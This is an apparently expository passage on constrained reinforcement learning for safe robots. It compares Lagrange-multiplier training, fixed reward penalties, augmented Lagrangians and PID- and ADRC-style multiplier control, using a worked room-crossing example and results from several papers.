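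In principle, a designer can remove this gap by adding the time and a flag for "already unsafe" to the robot's state. The first unsafe step then has a cost of 1 and later ones have a cost of 0, so the failure probability is again an ordinary expected cost.

Risk measures that depend on the spread of outcomes are harder to handle with a multiplier. Ghosh and Moharrami (2025), in *Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP*, study a limit on entropic risk, (1/α) log E[e^(αG)], where G is a safety score summed over the episode and a negative α gives bad episodes extra weight. The logarithm is outside the average, so no per-step reward of the form "reward plus λ times safety" represents the Lagrangian, and the duality gap may not be zero. The best policy may also need to depend on what happened earlier in the episode. They add a running budget to the state, which allows step-by-step calculation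 again when λ is fixed, but they cannot prove that the gap is zero. Without that proof, nothing guarantees that λ stays bounded, so they cap it. Their bounds on total lost return and total violation grow as K^(3/4) over K episodes, so halving the average error per episode can take 16 times as many episodes.

An exact method exists for some other measures. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) write CVaR using one extra variable t, roughly the cut-off between ordinary and bad outcomes. With t fixed, the limit becomes an ordinary expected-cost constraint and the usual duality applies. They then search over t separately. The method is exact if some policy satisfies the limit strictly for every t in an interval around the best one.

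However, they apply CVaR to the distribution of single steps instead of episode totals. Without discounting, a robot that takes five unsafe steps on every crossing would get the same score as one that takes 100 on one crossing in 20 and none on the others. The measure would therefore be of little help to a designer who worries about rare, very bad episodes. Lee and colleagues say that earlier work on CVaR of the episode total, including that of Chow and colleagues, did not establish any meaningful relation between the Lagrangian problem and the original one.

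A gap can also appear when the robot's physics is uncertain and the limit must hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a transition probability can lie anywhere in a range. The gap is positive, and it closes when the range shrinks to a single value.

### Training the policy and the price together

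A designer rarely knows λ* in advance, so training has to find it. The basic primal-dual method works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and a price, often λ = 0.
2. Run a batch of episodes and record the return R and cost C of each.
3. Take a policy-gradient step, using R − λC in place of R.
4. Estimate J_C from the batch and set λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(J_C − d)).
5. Return to step 2.

The step size η_λ controls how fast the multiplier changes. The multiplier rises when the robot crashes more often than the limit allows and falls when it crashes less often. It never falls below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward collisions.

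If the current policy is the best one for the current λ, the slope of the dual function is d − J_C, so the update in step 4 moves λ downhill on that function. If the policy has not yet adapted to the current λ, J_C describes behaviour learned under an older λ, and the step may go the wrong way. λ therefore has to change more slowly than the policy. Spoor and colleagues trace this scheme to Vivek Borkar's 2005 work on actor-critic methods, in which the policy and its value estimates settle on a fast timescale while λ changes on a slow one.

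Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the condition in terms of the step sizes for the multiplier λ and the policy. Both step sizes must shrink during training, slowly enough that λ and the policy parameters can still move any distance but fast enough that noise averages out. The ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's must also go to zero. For example, the step sizes at update k could be 1/k for λ and 1/k^0.6 for the policy. If the method uses a critic, the critic learns fastest.

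They guarantee only that training reaches a fixed point, which may be only locally optimal, and that the policy there satisfies the limit if every local minimum of the cost does. They give the example of a robot with a torque limit, which can always satisfy the limit by applying no torque, though this leaves it standing still. The usual two-speed argument also requires the best policy to change smoothly as λ changes, but in the room it jumps from one route to the other.

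Suppose the robot finds the best policy for the current λ before every update, and that η_λ = 200. Starting from zero, λ rises by 10 at each update while the robot takes the short route, until it reaches 120 and the robot switches to the long one. The risk is now 0.04 below the limit, so λ falls by 8 at each update until the robot switches back. It then repeats the cycle 120, 112, 104, 114, 106, 116, 108, 118, 110. The robot takes the long route at the five values above 111.1 and the short route at the four below. Averaged over the cycle, it takes the short route 4/9 of the time and has a risk of exactly 0.05, but none of the nine policies is the right one. A smaller η_λ would keep λ closer to 111.1, but still none of the policies would be the right one.

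### Why knowing λ* is not enough

Setting λ to exactly 111.1 would not help either, because both routes, and every mixture of them, would then have the same Lagrangian score. The expected policy gradient for the room, including the collision penalty, is (10 − 0.09λ)p(1 − p), which is zero for every p at λ*. A robot that takes the short route 90% of the time therefore gets no signal to change, although its collision probability of 0.091 is well over the limit.

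*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a general problem. Every policy that solves the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but other policies may maximise it too. In the paper's example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. If either region's multiplier is above 1, the agent does best by staying forever in the region with the higher multiplier. If both are below 1, it returns to the middle too often. At λ* both multipliers equal 1, every location adds the same amount to the Lagrangian, and every possible policy maximises it.

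They argue that such ties should be common. A problem with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained problem often needs a random one. When it does, the Lagrangian at λ* must have both deterministic and random policies among its maximisers.

Spoor and colleagues compared training at a fixed λ, chosen to suit each cost limit, with training that adjusts λ by the ordinary gradient update. They used four navigation tasks with two limits each. With a fixed λ, average cost exceeded the limit in four of the eight cases, and the highest was 28.05 against a limit of 25. With an updated λ, it exceeded the limit in three cases, by at most 1.73. The fixed values came from a grid with steps of about a fifth, so these results do not test the exact λ*, and a small change in λ can matter. In the room example, raising it from 110 to 112 is enough to change the best route.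 The results still suggest that a carefully chosen constant has no clear advantage in meeting the limit.

### The average policy and the last policy

Many proofs for primal-dual methods concern the average over training. In the room's nine-update cycle, that average is exactly right. To use this average, an engineer stores every policy from training and has the robot pick one at random.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and can be dangerous, because a single drawn policy may far exceed the limit. In the room, the danger depends on when the draw happens. If the robot draws again before each crossing, it behaves exactly like the optimal policy, which also takes the risky route on four crossings out of nine. If an engineer draws once and installs the result, the robot has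 a 4/9 chance of always taking the risky route and crashing on one crossing in ten.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to keep updating λ after training. They train one policy that takes λ as an extra input and learns how best to act for each value of λ. When the robot is in use, λ rises if the robot exceeds its allowance and falls if it stays below. Under their assumptions, the long-run average satisfies the constraint with probability 1, and the average reward comes within a small, adjustable distance of the best possible. In the room example, a collision would raise λ sharply and the robot would favour the long route for a while. But the guarantee applies only to the long-run average, so the risk on a particular crossing could exceed 0.05.

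Engineers usually deploy the last policy from training, but for a plain primal-dual method, the guarantee for the average does not cover that policy. With a last-iterate guarantee, the final policy has a return within ε of the optimum and exceeds the limit by at most ε.

Lu and colleagues obtain one with the augmented Lagrangian, a standard tool in optimisation that adds a quadratic penalty. Written for a cost limit, and as long as the risk is not too far below d, it is:

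J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) − (β/2)(J_C(π) − d)²

In the room, the new term breaks the tie in favour of the policy that takes the short route 4/9 of the time. With λ = λ* and β = 1,000, that policy still scores −15.56, while always taking the short route scores −16.81 and always taking the long one scores −16.36. The effective penalty for a collision is now λ + β(J_C − d). It is about 161 for a robot that always takes the short route, which pushes it towards the long one, and about 71 for a robot that always takes the long route, which pushes it towards the short one.

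At each stage, their algorithm finds a policy that nearly maximises this expression and then updates λ. They prove that the final policy converges to the optimum when the policy is either a table with separate action probabilities for every state or a log-linear policy, which computes those probabilities from a weighted sum of features that the designer chooses.

The guarantee requires every state to have some chance of being the starting state, so the robot would have to be started everywhere in the room, at every speed. The number of gradient calculations grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the error, so halving ε takes 64 times as many. For log-linear policies, the error from using a limited set of features must shrink as ε¹⁶, so halving ε requires making that error about 65,000 times smaller.

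*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that relaxes these conditions. It adds a small bonus for randomness in the policy, which breaks ties, and a term that steadies λ. In the room, with a bonus weight of 1, each λ has exactly one best policy, and the policy that takes the short route 4/9 of the time is best at λ ≈ 113.6. The program can start in the same place every time and, like the basic algorithm, takes one policy step per multiplier step.

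| Method | Policy | Gradient calculations | Permitted feature error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian | Table | 1/ε⁶ | None arises |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Log-linear | 1/ε⁶ | ε¹⁶ |
| Randomness bonus | Table | 1/ε^3.5 | None arises |
| Randomness bonus | Log-linear | 1/ε^3.5 | ε⁴ |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms, which can be large. The faster rate also requires a good starting policy, which comes from solving the first stage accurately. In a problem much like the room, with a single choice between two actions, a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating while a version of the new method settled on the optimum.

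Neither proof covers the neural networks that most robots would use. Both algorithms also update λ with the policy's exact expected cost, which a robot can only estimate from its episodes. Lu and colleagues did test the augmented Lagrangian with neural networks on simulated control tasks, where it performed about as well as established methods that have no last-iterate guarantee.

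## Can risk simply be subtracted from the reward?

A multiplier method needs a threshold, a running estimate of the risk and a rule for updating λ. A designer can skip all three by choosing λ once, subtracting λ times the cost from the reward, and training the robot as usual.

### What the penalty makes possible

At each step, the robot receives the penalised reward:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ c(s, a)

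Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and c the cost. Any standard learning algorithm can maximise this while λ stays fixed. Tessler and colleagues note that a critic can then learn from each step without waiting for the episode to end. Their own method adapts λ using the costs of whole episodes, and uses the penalised reward only to guide the policy between updates to λ.

A constant λ also makes the critic easier to train. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, describe a simple learner in which one network predicts the penalised return while λ changes after every episode. Each large change in λ makes the network's predictions out of date, and relearning them is slow. One remedy is to predict reward and cost separately and combine them using the current λ only when choosing an action.

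The penalty can also be written as a bonus. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain, 2021) adds λ to the reward for every step the robot spends in the safe set. If c is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one, the bonus equals λ − λc, so this reward is always λ higher than the penalised one. The task in that paper never ends, while Chen and colleagues count safe steps over a fixed number of steps. In both settings the extra λ raises every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy is the same with a bonus as with a penalty.

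That is no longer true when the policy affects how long the episode lasts. In the room, where each step has a reward of −1, a bonus of 2 per safe step would give the robot a net reward of 1 for every safe step it spent away from the dock, so its best policy would be never to arrive.

### A penalty is supposed to change the best policy

Chen and colleagues use "reward shaping" for any combination of reward and safety requirements. More narrowly, the term means adding terms to the reward that speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Potential-based shaping does this by giving each state s a number Φ(s) and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.

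Suppose there is no discounting and Φ is minus the distance to the dock. The robot gets extra reward for each step towards the dock and loses it again if it backs away. Over an episode, these extra rewards add up to the final Φ minus the initial Φ, because the values in between cancel. If Φ is 0 in every state that ends an episode, including a crash, the total depends only on where the robot started, so it gains the same amount on both routes.

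A collision penalty doesn't cancel in this way. At λ = 150, it lowers the short route's expected score by 15 and the long route's by 1.5, which reverses their order. The choice of λ therefore determines how the robot behaves.

### The designer learns the risk only after training

The room shows what different fixed penalties do. The table includes the policy of driving into the nearest table leg on the third step.

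| Fixed penalty λ | Best policy | Return before the penalty | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7.8 | Drive into the table leg | −3 | 1 |
| 7.8 to 111.1 | Short route | −10 | 0.10 |
| Above 111.1 | Long route | −20 | 0.01 |

A designer could not predict from the number 50 that the robot will crash on one crossing in ten, so the designer has to train the robot, measure the risk, change λ and train again.

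In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make this a central argument against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. Their evidence comes from supervised learning rather than robots, but the difficulty is the same. In one experiment, at least half of a neural network's weights had to be zero. Finding a suitable penalty took seven training runs, two to bracket the target and five to close in on it.

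In another experiment, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages of 54% or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. When they adapted the penalty instead, 15 of the 20 step sizes on the same grid hit the target. Accuracy in those runs was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest fixed penalty. They concede that a finer sweep might have found a suitable value between 1 and 2.15, so the experiment shows that a fixed penalty is hard to tune, not that tuning is impossible.

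Results in control tasks are similar. In *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021), the method that adapts the weight met the required safety probabilities, while two fixed weights did not. The policy trained with one of the fixed weights earned more reward, as expected of a policy that takes more risk. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) also reports fewer and smaller violations with learned multipliers than with fixed ones.

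Ramirez and colleagues also argue that explicit limits improve accountability. Raising a collision limit from 0.05 to 0.10 is a visible decision that somebody can challenge. Lowering λ from 150 to 100 has a similar effect on the robot's behavior, but it looks like routine tuning.

### A small penalty can make crashing worthwhile

The top row of the table illustrates a more general problem. Suppose a robot starts 20 steps from its goal, each step reduces its return by 1, and reaching the goal adds 5. Finishing gives a return of 5 − 20 = −15. If the penalty for a crash is 10, crashing on the first step gives −1 − 10 = −11. The robot gets a higher return by crashing at once because it avoids the penalties for the other 19 steps.

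Finishing is the better choice only if the penalty exceeds 14. From 40 steps away, the penalty has to exceed 34, so a value that works near the goal can fail farther away. The problem is worse early in training. A robot that still needs 200 steps to find the goal would do better to crash unless the penalty exceeded 194. Once it has learned to crash immediately, it stops gaining experience of reaching the goal and may never discover the 20-step route.

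Adapting the multiplier λ corrects the incentive to crash. If the limit is 0.05 and the robot crashes in every episode, λ keeps rising until the penalty outweighs what the robot gains by crashing. The robot still has to explore enough to find the goal, and the multiplier doesn't help with that. A designer can also remove the incentive directly by letting the episode continue after a collision, with the time penalty still applied.

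### Rescaling the reward changes the level of safety

Suppose λ is 150, so the robot takes the long route. An engineer then decides that time matters more and changes the reward from −1 to −10 per step. The short route now scores −100 − 15 = −115 and the long one −200 − 1.5 = −201.5. The robot switches to the short route, and its collision probability rises from 0.01 to 0.10 even though λ is unchanged. A change of units that multiplied every reward by ten would have the same effect.

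With a threshold, the limit stays at 0.05 and only the multiplier that enforces it changes, from 111.1 to 1,111. Adaptive training can find the new value, but a multiplier that starts from zero with the old step size needs about ten times as many updates to reach it. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) adds a correction that makes training insensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost.

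Differences in scale also make it hard to reuse a penalty on another task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of eight fixed multipliers, from 0.3 to 1,000, in five simulated environments. The largest multiplier that kept the average return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in a simple grid task, 10 in two other environments and 30 in the remaining two. A multiplier of 30 that suits one robot could therefore stop another from doing its job.

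### Some trade-offs are out of reach

No penalty in the room's table gives a collision probability of 0.05. Reaching it requires mixing the two routes, and no fixed λ makes that mixture the only optimal policy. Sweeping λ can still help, because the designer can keep one policy from each side of the limit and have the robot choose randomly between them before every crossing.

Mixing may not be acceptable, for example if people nearby need to know which way the robot will go. Suppose the robot has to take the same route every time, and the best single route within the limit is a middle one with a return of −17 and a collision probability of 0.05. At λ = 111.1 this route scores −22.6, while both of the others score −21.1. At any other λ, one of them beats it by more, so even a very fine sweep over λ will never find the middle route.

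Ramirez and colleagues show the same thing with a calculation. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε, which lies between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. With a fixed penalty c, the task becomes minimising cos x + c sin x, which is lowest at one end of the range. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, it is at 0, which is needlessly cautious.

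Adapting c alone does not solve this problem, because the plain multiplier update does not converge on it. Ramirez and colleagues recover the right answer only after damping the update, which they describe as equivalent to using the augmented Lagrangian. In the room, the augmented Lagrangian's quadratic term would make the middle route the best of the three at λ = 111.1 if β were above about 1,800.

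### Penalties that apply only near the limit

A designer can also penalise only the excess over the threshold d by maximising J_R − ρφ(J_C − d), where ρ is a fixed coefficient and φ is zero for any policy whose J_C is at or below d. The shape of φ determines whether this recovers the constrained solution, as *CSPO* (2026) explains.

If φ is the size of the excess, any ρ above 111.1 is large enough to make the best policy exactly the constrained one. Between the long and short routes, return rises by 111.1 for each unit of added risk, so with such a ρ, going past 0.05 lowers the penalized return. If φ is the square of the excess, the penalty for a tiny excess is almost zero, so the best policy always goes slightly over. With ρ = 10,000 its risk is about 0.056, and only an infinite ρ would bring it down to 0.05. According to *CSPO*, large coefficients can also make gradients noisier and policies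 too cautious.

These penalties are less simple than r − λc because the excess depends on the average over many episodes. The program therefore has to estimate J_C and compare it with d, as a multiplier method does.

A logarithmic barrier acts before the policy reaches the limit. It adds log(d − J_C)/t to the objective, where t sets how sharply the barrier rises. This penalizes extra risk at a rate of 1/(t(d − J_C)) per unit. In the room, with t = 100, the penalty rate is 0.25 at a risk of 0.01 but reaches 100 at 0.0499. The best policy has a risk just under the limit, where the penalty rate equals the gain of 111.1. The logarithm is undefined for a policy that is already over the limit, so training needs some way to start from an unsafe policy.

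In *P2BPO*, Dey, Dasgupta and Dey (2024) smooth the corner of the ordinary excess penalty so that a small penalty also applies inside the limit. They illustrate this with a grid where the robot may enter at most two hazard squares. An ordinary penalty affects only the paths that enter three or four, while theirs also slightly penalizes the path that enters two. They raise and lower the penalty coefficient by the same rule as a Lagrange multiplier.

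They report that their method had the highest return among the methods that met the cost limit of 25 in seven of eight simulated tasks. In the eighth, where a point robot navigates to goals, their method averaged a cost of 27 and a return of 12, while an ordinary Lagrangian method averaged a cost of 20 and a return of 15. In one of the seven, their method's return was −0.2, and the only other method that met the limit had a lower return. Each method had only three training seeds per task, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

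### When a fixed penalty is good enough

Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that fixed penalties are easy to use and often adequate. The designer keeps the usual training program and avoids multiplier updates, which can oscillate. Penalties also suit quantities such as jerky motion, where less is better but no particular level is unacceptable. Computing time is a weak reason to prefer penalties, since a multiplier added about 5% and 2% in Ramirez and colleagues' two timing tests.

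*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the robot's state and proves that a large enough fixed penalty keeps the probability of exceeding a cost cap below a chosen level.

A similar argument works in the room if we add a perfectly safe route with a return of −30. No policy has a return above −3, so any policy that crashes more than 5% of the time scores less than −3 − 0.05λ. At λ = 540 such a policy scores below −30, which is worse than the safe route, so the best policy must meet the limit. But that policy is very cautious, because the robot takes the long route every time and gets a return of −20, when it could get −15.56 within the limit.

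A hand-tuned penalty is a reasonable choice when the designer can train several times and will measure the risk of the final policy. In Spoor and colleagues' comparison, carefully chosen constants met the limits almost as often as adapted multipliers. There is more reason to adapt the multiplier when the reward, the robot or the task will change, since each change may require tuning the penalty again.

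### Turning reward terms into constraints

In robotics, the reward often already contains many penalties, such as those for slipping, stumbling and jerky motion, and engineers have to balance the weights by hand. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier walking controllers with between six and 14 reward terms. Its own controller keeps three, for following speed commands, saving torque and moving smoothly, and expresses the other requirements as 11 constraints on such things as joint limits, body contact, foot slip and gait. An engineer can set many of these constraints in physical units, for example by requiring the feet to rise at least seven centimetres.

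They trained with a logarithmic barrier, temporarily loosening any limit that the current policy exceeded. In simulation, controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms, met all their constraints. Between robots, the team changed only one reward coefficient and some limits that depend on body size and shape. When they doubled the weight on torque or smoothness, the controller's behavior changed but it still met every constraint. With a fixed weighted sum, such a change could have affected safety too.

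They also tuned a controller with 12 reward terms for one robot, Raibo, and applied the same weights to Anymal C, which is twice as heavy. Anymal C followed commands poorly and held its legs in unusual positions because the sizes of the reward terms had shifted. The version with constraints transferred much better. On Raibo, the reward-only controller had followed commands more accurately, with an average error of 0.36, compared with 0.50 for the constrained version. The constrained version's error fell to 0.37 when it used the same formula for the tracking reward, but the team had to retune its reward coefficients.

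In one worked example, a team started with a robot that stumbled, slipped and had the wrong gait. Fixing these problems took nine rounds of training by adjusting reward weights and three by using constraints. In the reward-weight version, a heavier penalty on slipping fixed the slipping but slowed the robot down. The final controllers were similar, with the constrained one slightly better on speed, slip and gait. The comparison is only suggestive, because the same people did both and mostly changed the weights by factors of 100. An engineer with better guesses might have needed fewer rounds.

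*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) set the reward to zero and wrote the task entirely as constraints. Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic, wheeled legs, had to stand up from arbitrary poses. The constraints covered its final pose, falls, body contact, leg speed and tilt. The Lagrange multipliers act as the weights, and training adjusts them.

In simulation, five hand-designed rewards failed to bring the robot upright, while a version with only the pose and fall constraints succeeded. Ishihara and colleagues do not rule out that some other reward function could work. The learning algorithm also mattered, because one standard Lagrangian method failed on the same constraints and another learned more slowly than theirs.

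The robot did not fully meet every constraint. The limit on body contact was zero, but the policy trained with all five types of constraint had a contact rate of 0.6%, slightly higher than the 0.5% for the policy trained with only the pose and fall constraints. The multipliers for pose, contact and leg speed kept growing during training, which Ishihara and colleagues take as a sign that these limits were hard to meet. A constraint that the robot never quite satisfies works much like a penalty that keeps increasing, so its weight relative to the other constraints depends on when training stops.

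Both teams also ran their policies on physical robots. Ishihara and colleagues expect their approach to be difficult to use for tasks such as walking as fast as possible, which have no target level to specify. For those tasks, they suggest combining constraints with a reward, as Kim and colleagues did.

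## Why does the multiplier oscillate, and what steadies it?

An adaptive multiplier can bring a robot's average risk to the limit while the risk keeps swinging above and below it throughout training. In the earlier room example, the risk swung because the robot adapted fully to each new multiplier value and so jumped from one route to the other. A neural network changes more gradually, which smooths out the jumps but causes its own oscillation. Stooke and colleagues saw the cost oscillate, or overshoot and settle slowly, in most of the Safety Gym tasks where they ran the standard update.

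### A price that arrives late

Let v = J_C − d be the violation, the amount by which risk exceeds the limit. If we treat training as continuous and write a prime for the rate of change per update, a simple model of the process is:

λ′ = a·v

v′ = −b(λ − λ*)

The first line is the usual multiplier update with step size a. The second describes the policy: risk falls when the price is above λ* and rises when it is below, and b sets how quickly. Differentiating the second line and substituting the first gives:

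v″ = −ab·v

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The violation oscillates with a period of 2π/√(ab) updates and never settles, and λ lags it by a quarter of a cycle.

In the room, if the policy's step size is 1, b is about 1/2025 near the best policy. With a = 20, one cycle takes about 63 updates. The table shows what happens to a swing of 0.01 in the collision probability.

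| Update | Collision probability | λ | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 111.1 | λ rising |
| 16 | 0.05 | 113.1 | Risk falling |
| 32 | 0.04 | 111.1 | λ falling |
| 47 | 0.05 | 109.1 | Risk rising |
| 63 | 0.06 | 111.1 | λ rising |

At update 0 the multiplier λ has the right value, but the robot's risk is over its limit, so λ keeps rising. By the time the risk is back at the limit of 0.05, λ is too high and pushes the risk below it. The basic primal-dual method updates the policy and λ from the same batch of episodes, which makes the oscillation worse. With these step sizes, a small swing grows by about 37% per cycle.

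Many problems have some natural damping. Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by John Platt and Alan Barr, in which the damping comes from the curvature of the Lagrangian. If the Lagrangian curves enough around the best policy, the oscillation dies out. The room example has no such curvature, because every mixture of the two routes has the same score at λ*.

Raising the multiplier's step size, a, can reduce the oscillations, but it can also lower the return. In the simple model, if λ starts a given distance from λ*, quadrupling a halves both the period of the oscillation and the size of the violations. Stooke and colleagues also found that a larger step size made the cost oscillations shorter and smaller, and eventually eliminated them, on DoggoGoal2, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot walks to goals among hazards. However, the final return fell too. On a related task,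 a high step size made the multiplier swing between extremes, which left the robot little chance to learn from its rewards.

### Adding friction

Suppose the multiplier also responds to the change in the violation:

λ′ = a·v + k·v′

The violation then follows v″ + bk·v′ + ab·v = 0, where the middle term damps the oscillation. The risk settles fastest without oscillating when k = 2√(a/b), which is about 400 in the room example. Summing k·v′ over time gives k·v, so in practice the damping is added to the multiplier as a term proportional to the current violation. With k = 400, being 0.01 over the limit immediately raises the multiplier by 4, and this increase disappears as soon as the risk is back at the limit.

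Control engineers have long used this idea in PID controllers, which combine proportional, integral and derivative terms. Stooke and colleagues applied it to the multiplier:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

- **Proportional:** Δ is the current violation, J_C − d. It supplies the friction.
- **Integral:** I is the running sum of past violations, which the program never lets fall below zero. With K_P = K_D = 0, this term alone gives the standard multiplier update.
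- **Derivative:** ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. It can raise the price before the robot reaches its limit.

The integral term is necessary because the proportional and derivative terms are both zero once the risk settles at the limit, so the integral term must supply the whole multiplier of 111.1. The derivative term matters while the risk is still rising. If the collision probability rises from 0.02 to 0.04 and K_P = K_D = 400, the proportional term lowers the multiplier by 4 because the robot is still under its limit, but the derivative term raises it by 8.

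Stooke and colleagues combined this rule with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm that restricts how far each update can change the policy. On DoggoGoal2, with a cost limit of 50, they tried a wide range of values for K_I, each with K_P at 0, 0.25 and 1. When K_I was above 0.0001, proportional control removed most of the oscillation that could be distinguished from noise. Returns stayed fairly high when K_I was below 0.1.

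With a proportional term, the robot also reached combinations of high return and low total violation, summed over the whole of training, that the standard update did not reach at any step size. Total violation also fell over a wide range of the integral gain K_I on three other tasks, with point, car and dog robots. In another test, the derivative term removed an overshoot that remained under proportional and integral control.

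These results are good evidence that damping helps on the tasks tested, particularly because the standard method's step size was swept too. But each setting had only four runs, and the PID gains were tuned by hand.

### Estimating what pushes the cost

PID control has three gains to choose, and values that work well for one robot may work badly for another. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this tuning with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a method from 1998. ADRC treats everything that changes the cost unpredictably, including noise and the policy's own learning, as one disturbance. The controller includes an observer that estimates this disturbance from recent costs, and it adjusts λ to cancel the disturbance.

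The method also replaces the fixed limit d with a moving target r, which starts at the robot's current cost and settles smoothly at d. If the cost is initially steady at 60, the limit is 25 and the tightening rate is 0.1 per update, the target is about 51 after 10 updates and 26 after 50. The multiplier therefore doesn't have to correct a large initial violation all at once.

Writing x for the measured cost, the update is:

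λ = K_P(x − r) + K_I ∫(x − r) dt + K_D(x′ − r′) − r″

K_P = k₁ + ωk₂, K_I = ωk₁, K_D = k₂ + ω

The program sets λ to zero if the result is negative. The designer chooses k₁ and k₂. The program sets ω, which determines how quickly the observer reacts, and revises it during training according to how abruptly the cost has been changing. The method adds a moving target and changing gains to ordinary PID control, and becomes ordinary PID control once the target has settled and ω stops changing. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method estimates disturbances more accurately and with less delay than integral control, but only for a simplified model of how cost responds to λ.

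The experiments used car, racecar and ant-like robots on four tasks each, with four learning algorithms and five seeds. The cost limit was always 25. The table shows the share of training episodes that exceeded this limit in four of the tests with PPO.

| Robot and task | Standard update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, pressing buttons | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% |
| Car, circling | 46.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% |
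| Racecar, reaching goals | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% |
| Racecar, pushing a box | 57.9% | 70.8% | 47.3% |

ADRC reduced the violation rate by 33% to 60% compared with PID. PID did worse than the standard update on two of the four tests. In a racecar test, removing either the moving target or the changing gains from ADRC raised the violation rate from 33% to between 54% and 65%, so both parts seem to contribute. PID's rate on that test was 79%.

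The abstract reports larger gains, with up to 74% fewer violations, 89% smaller violations and 67% lower average cost. These percentages match a comparison between PID and one setting of k₁ on the racecar goal task. An appendix lists the same ADRC figures for a different test, in which a car trained with another algorithm pushes a box. Compared with the PID figures for that test, the reductions would be 47%, 48% and 30%.

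More cautious policies also tend to have lower violation rates, since a policy can meet a limit on average cost and still exceed it in many episodes. With one learning algorithm on Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, ADRC cut the violation rate from 39.3% to 0.9%. But the average cost also fell from 24.4 to 12.0 and the average reward from 1,448 to 1,081, so PID with a lower cost limit might have achieved some of the same improvement.

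Caution doesn't explain every result. On a swimming robot, ADRC lowered the violation rate from 35% to 11% while the reward rose from 27.7 to 35.7. But with the learning algorithm DDPG, the circling car exceeded the limit in 51.5% of episodes under ADRC, compared with 39.8% under PID.

### Putting the friction in the penalty

The augmented Lagrangian also damps the oscillation. Its quadratic penalty adds β(J_C − d) to the effective multiplier. This is a proportional term with K_P = β, so following the gradient of the augmented Lagrangian amounts to proportional-integral control.

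Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, combine this penalty with PPO. For each constraint i, with violation φ_i, their objective is:

J_R − Σ λ_i φ_i − (β/2) Σ max(0, φ_i)²

The penalty applies only when the cost is above the limit. The paper includes a proof that, under certain conditions and with λ close enough to its optimal value, a finite β is enough to recover local solutions of the constrained problem. However, the policy update printed in the paper squares PPO's estimate of how the cost changes during that update. This estimate leaves out the existing violation, so the penalty in training may act differently from the one in the theorem.

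A second version, PPO-EAL-m, adds what they call momentum to the multiplier update:

λ ← max(0, λ + α·φ + k(J_C − J_C,old))

Here α is the multiplier's step size and J_C,old is the previous cost. They describe k as a derivative gain, but λ accumulates these changes from one update to the next. As long as λ stays above zero, the changes add up to k times the total change in cost, so the new term acts like the proportional term in the room example.

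They tested both versions on four simulated robots and limited the share of time steps in which each robot broke a physical bound. For the four-legged ANYmal-C, the limits were 1% for joint position, 0.1% for joint speed and 0.005% for torque. The table shows average reward over the last 100 training steps.

| Task | PPO without constraints | Standard multiplier | PPO-EAL-m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 596.4 | 597.4 | 597.7 |
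| Balancing a double pendulum | 577.3 | 575.3 | 577.3 |
| Reaching with a Franka arm | 18.5 | 18.7 | 33.7 |
| Walking with ANYmal-C | 27.2 | 27.1 | 27.6 |

PPO-EAL-m met every limit. Ding and colleagues mark the standard multiplier as meeting them too, although its average rate of speed violations with the double pendulum was 1.1%, above the 1% limit. The new method was therefore little better at meeting the limits on these tasks, and its reward was less than 2% higher on all but the arm.

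The large difference on the arm probably has causes other than a steadier multiplier. PPO without constraints could use any policy available to the constrained methods, yet it earned only 18.5, so ordinary training must have failed to find a good policy. A method that uses a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier reached 33.3.

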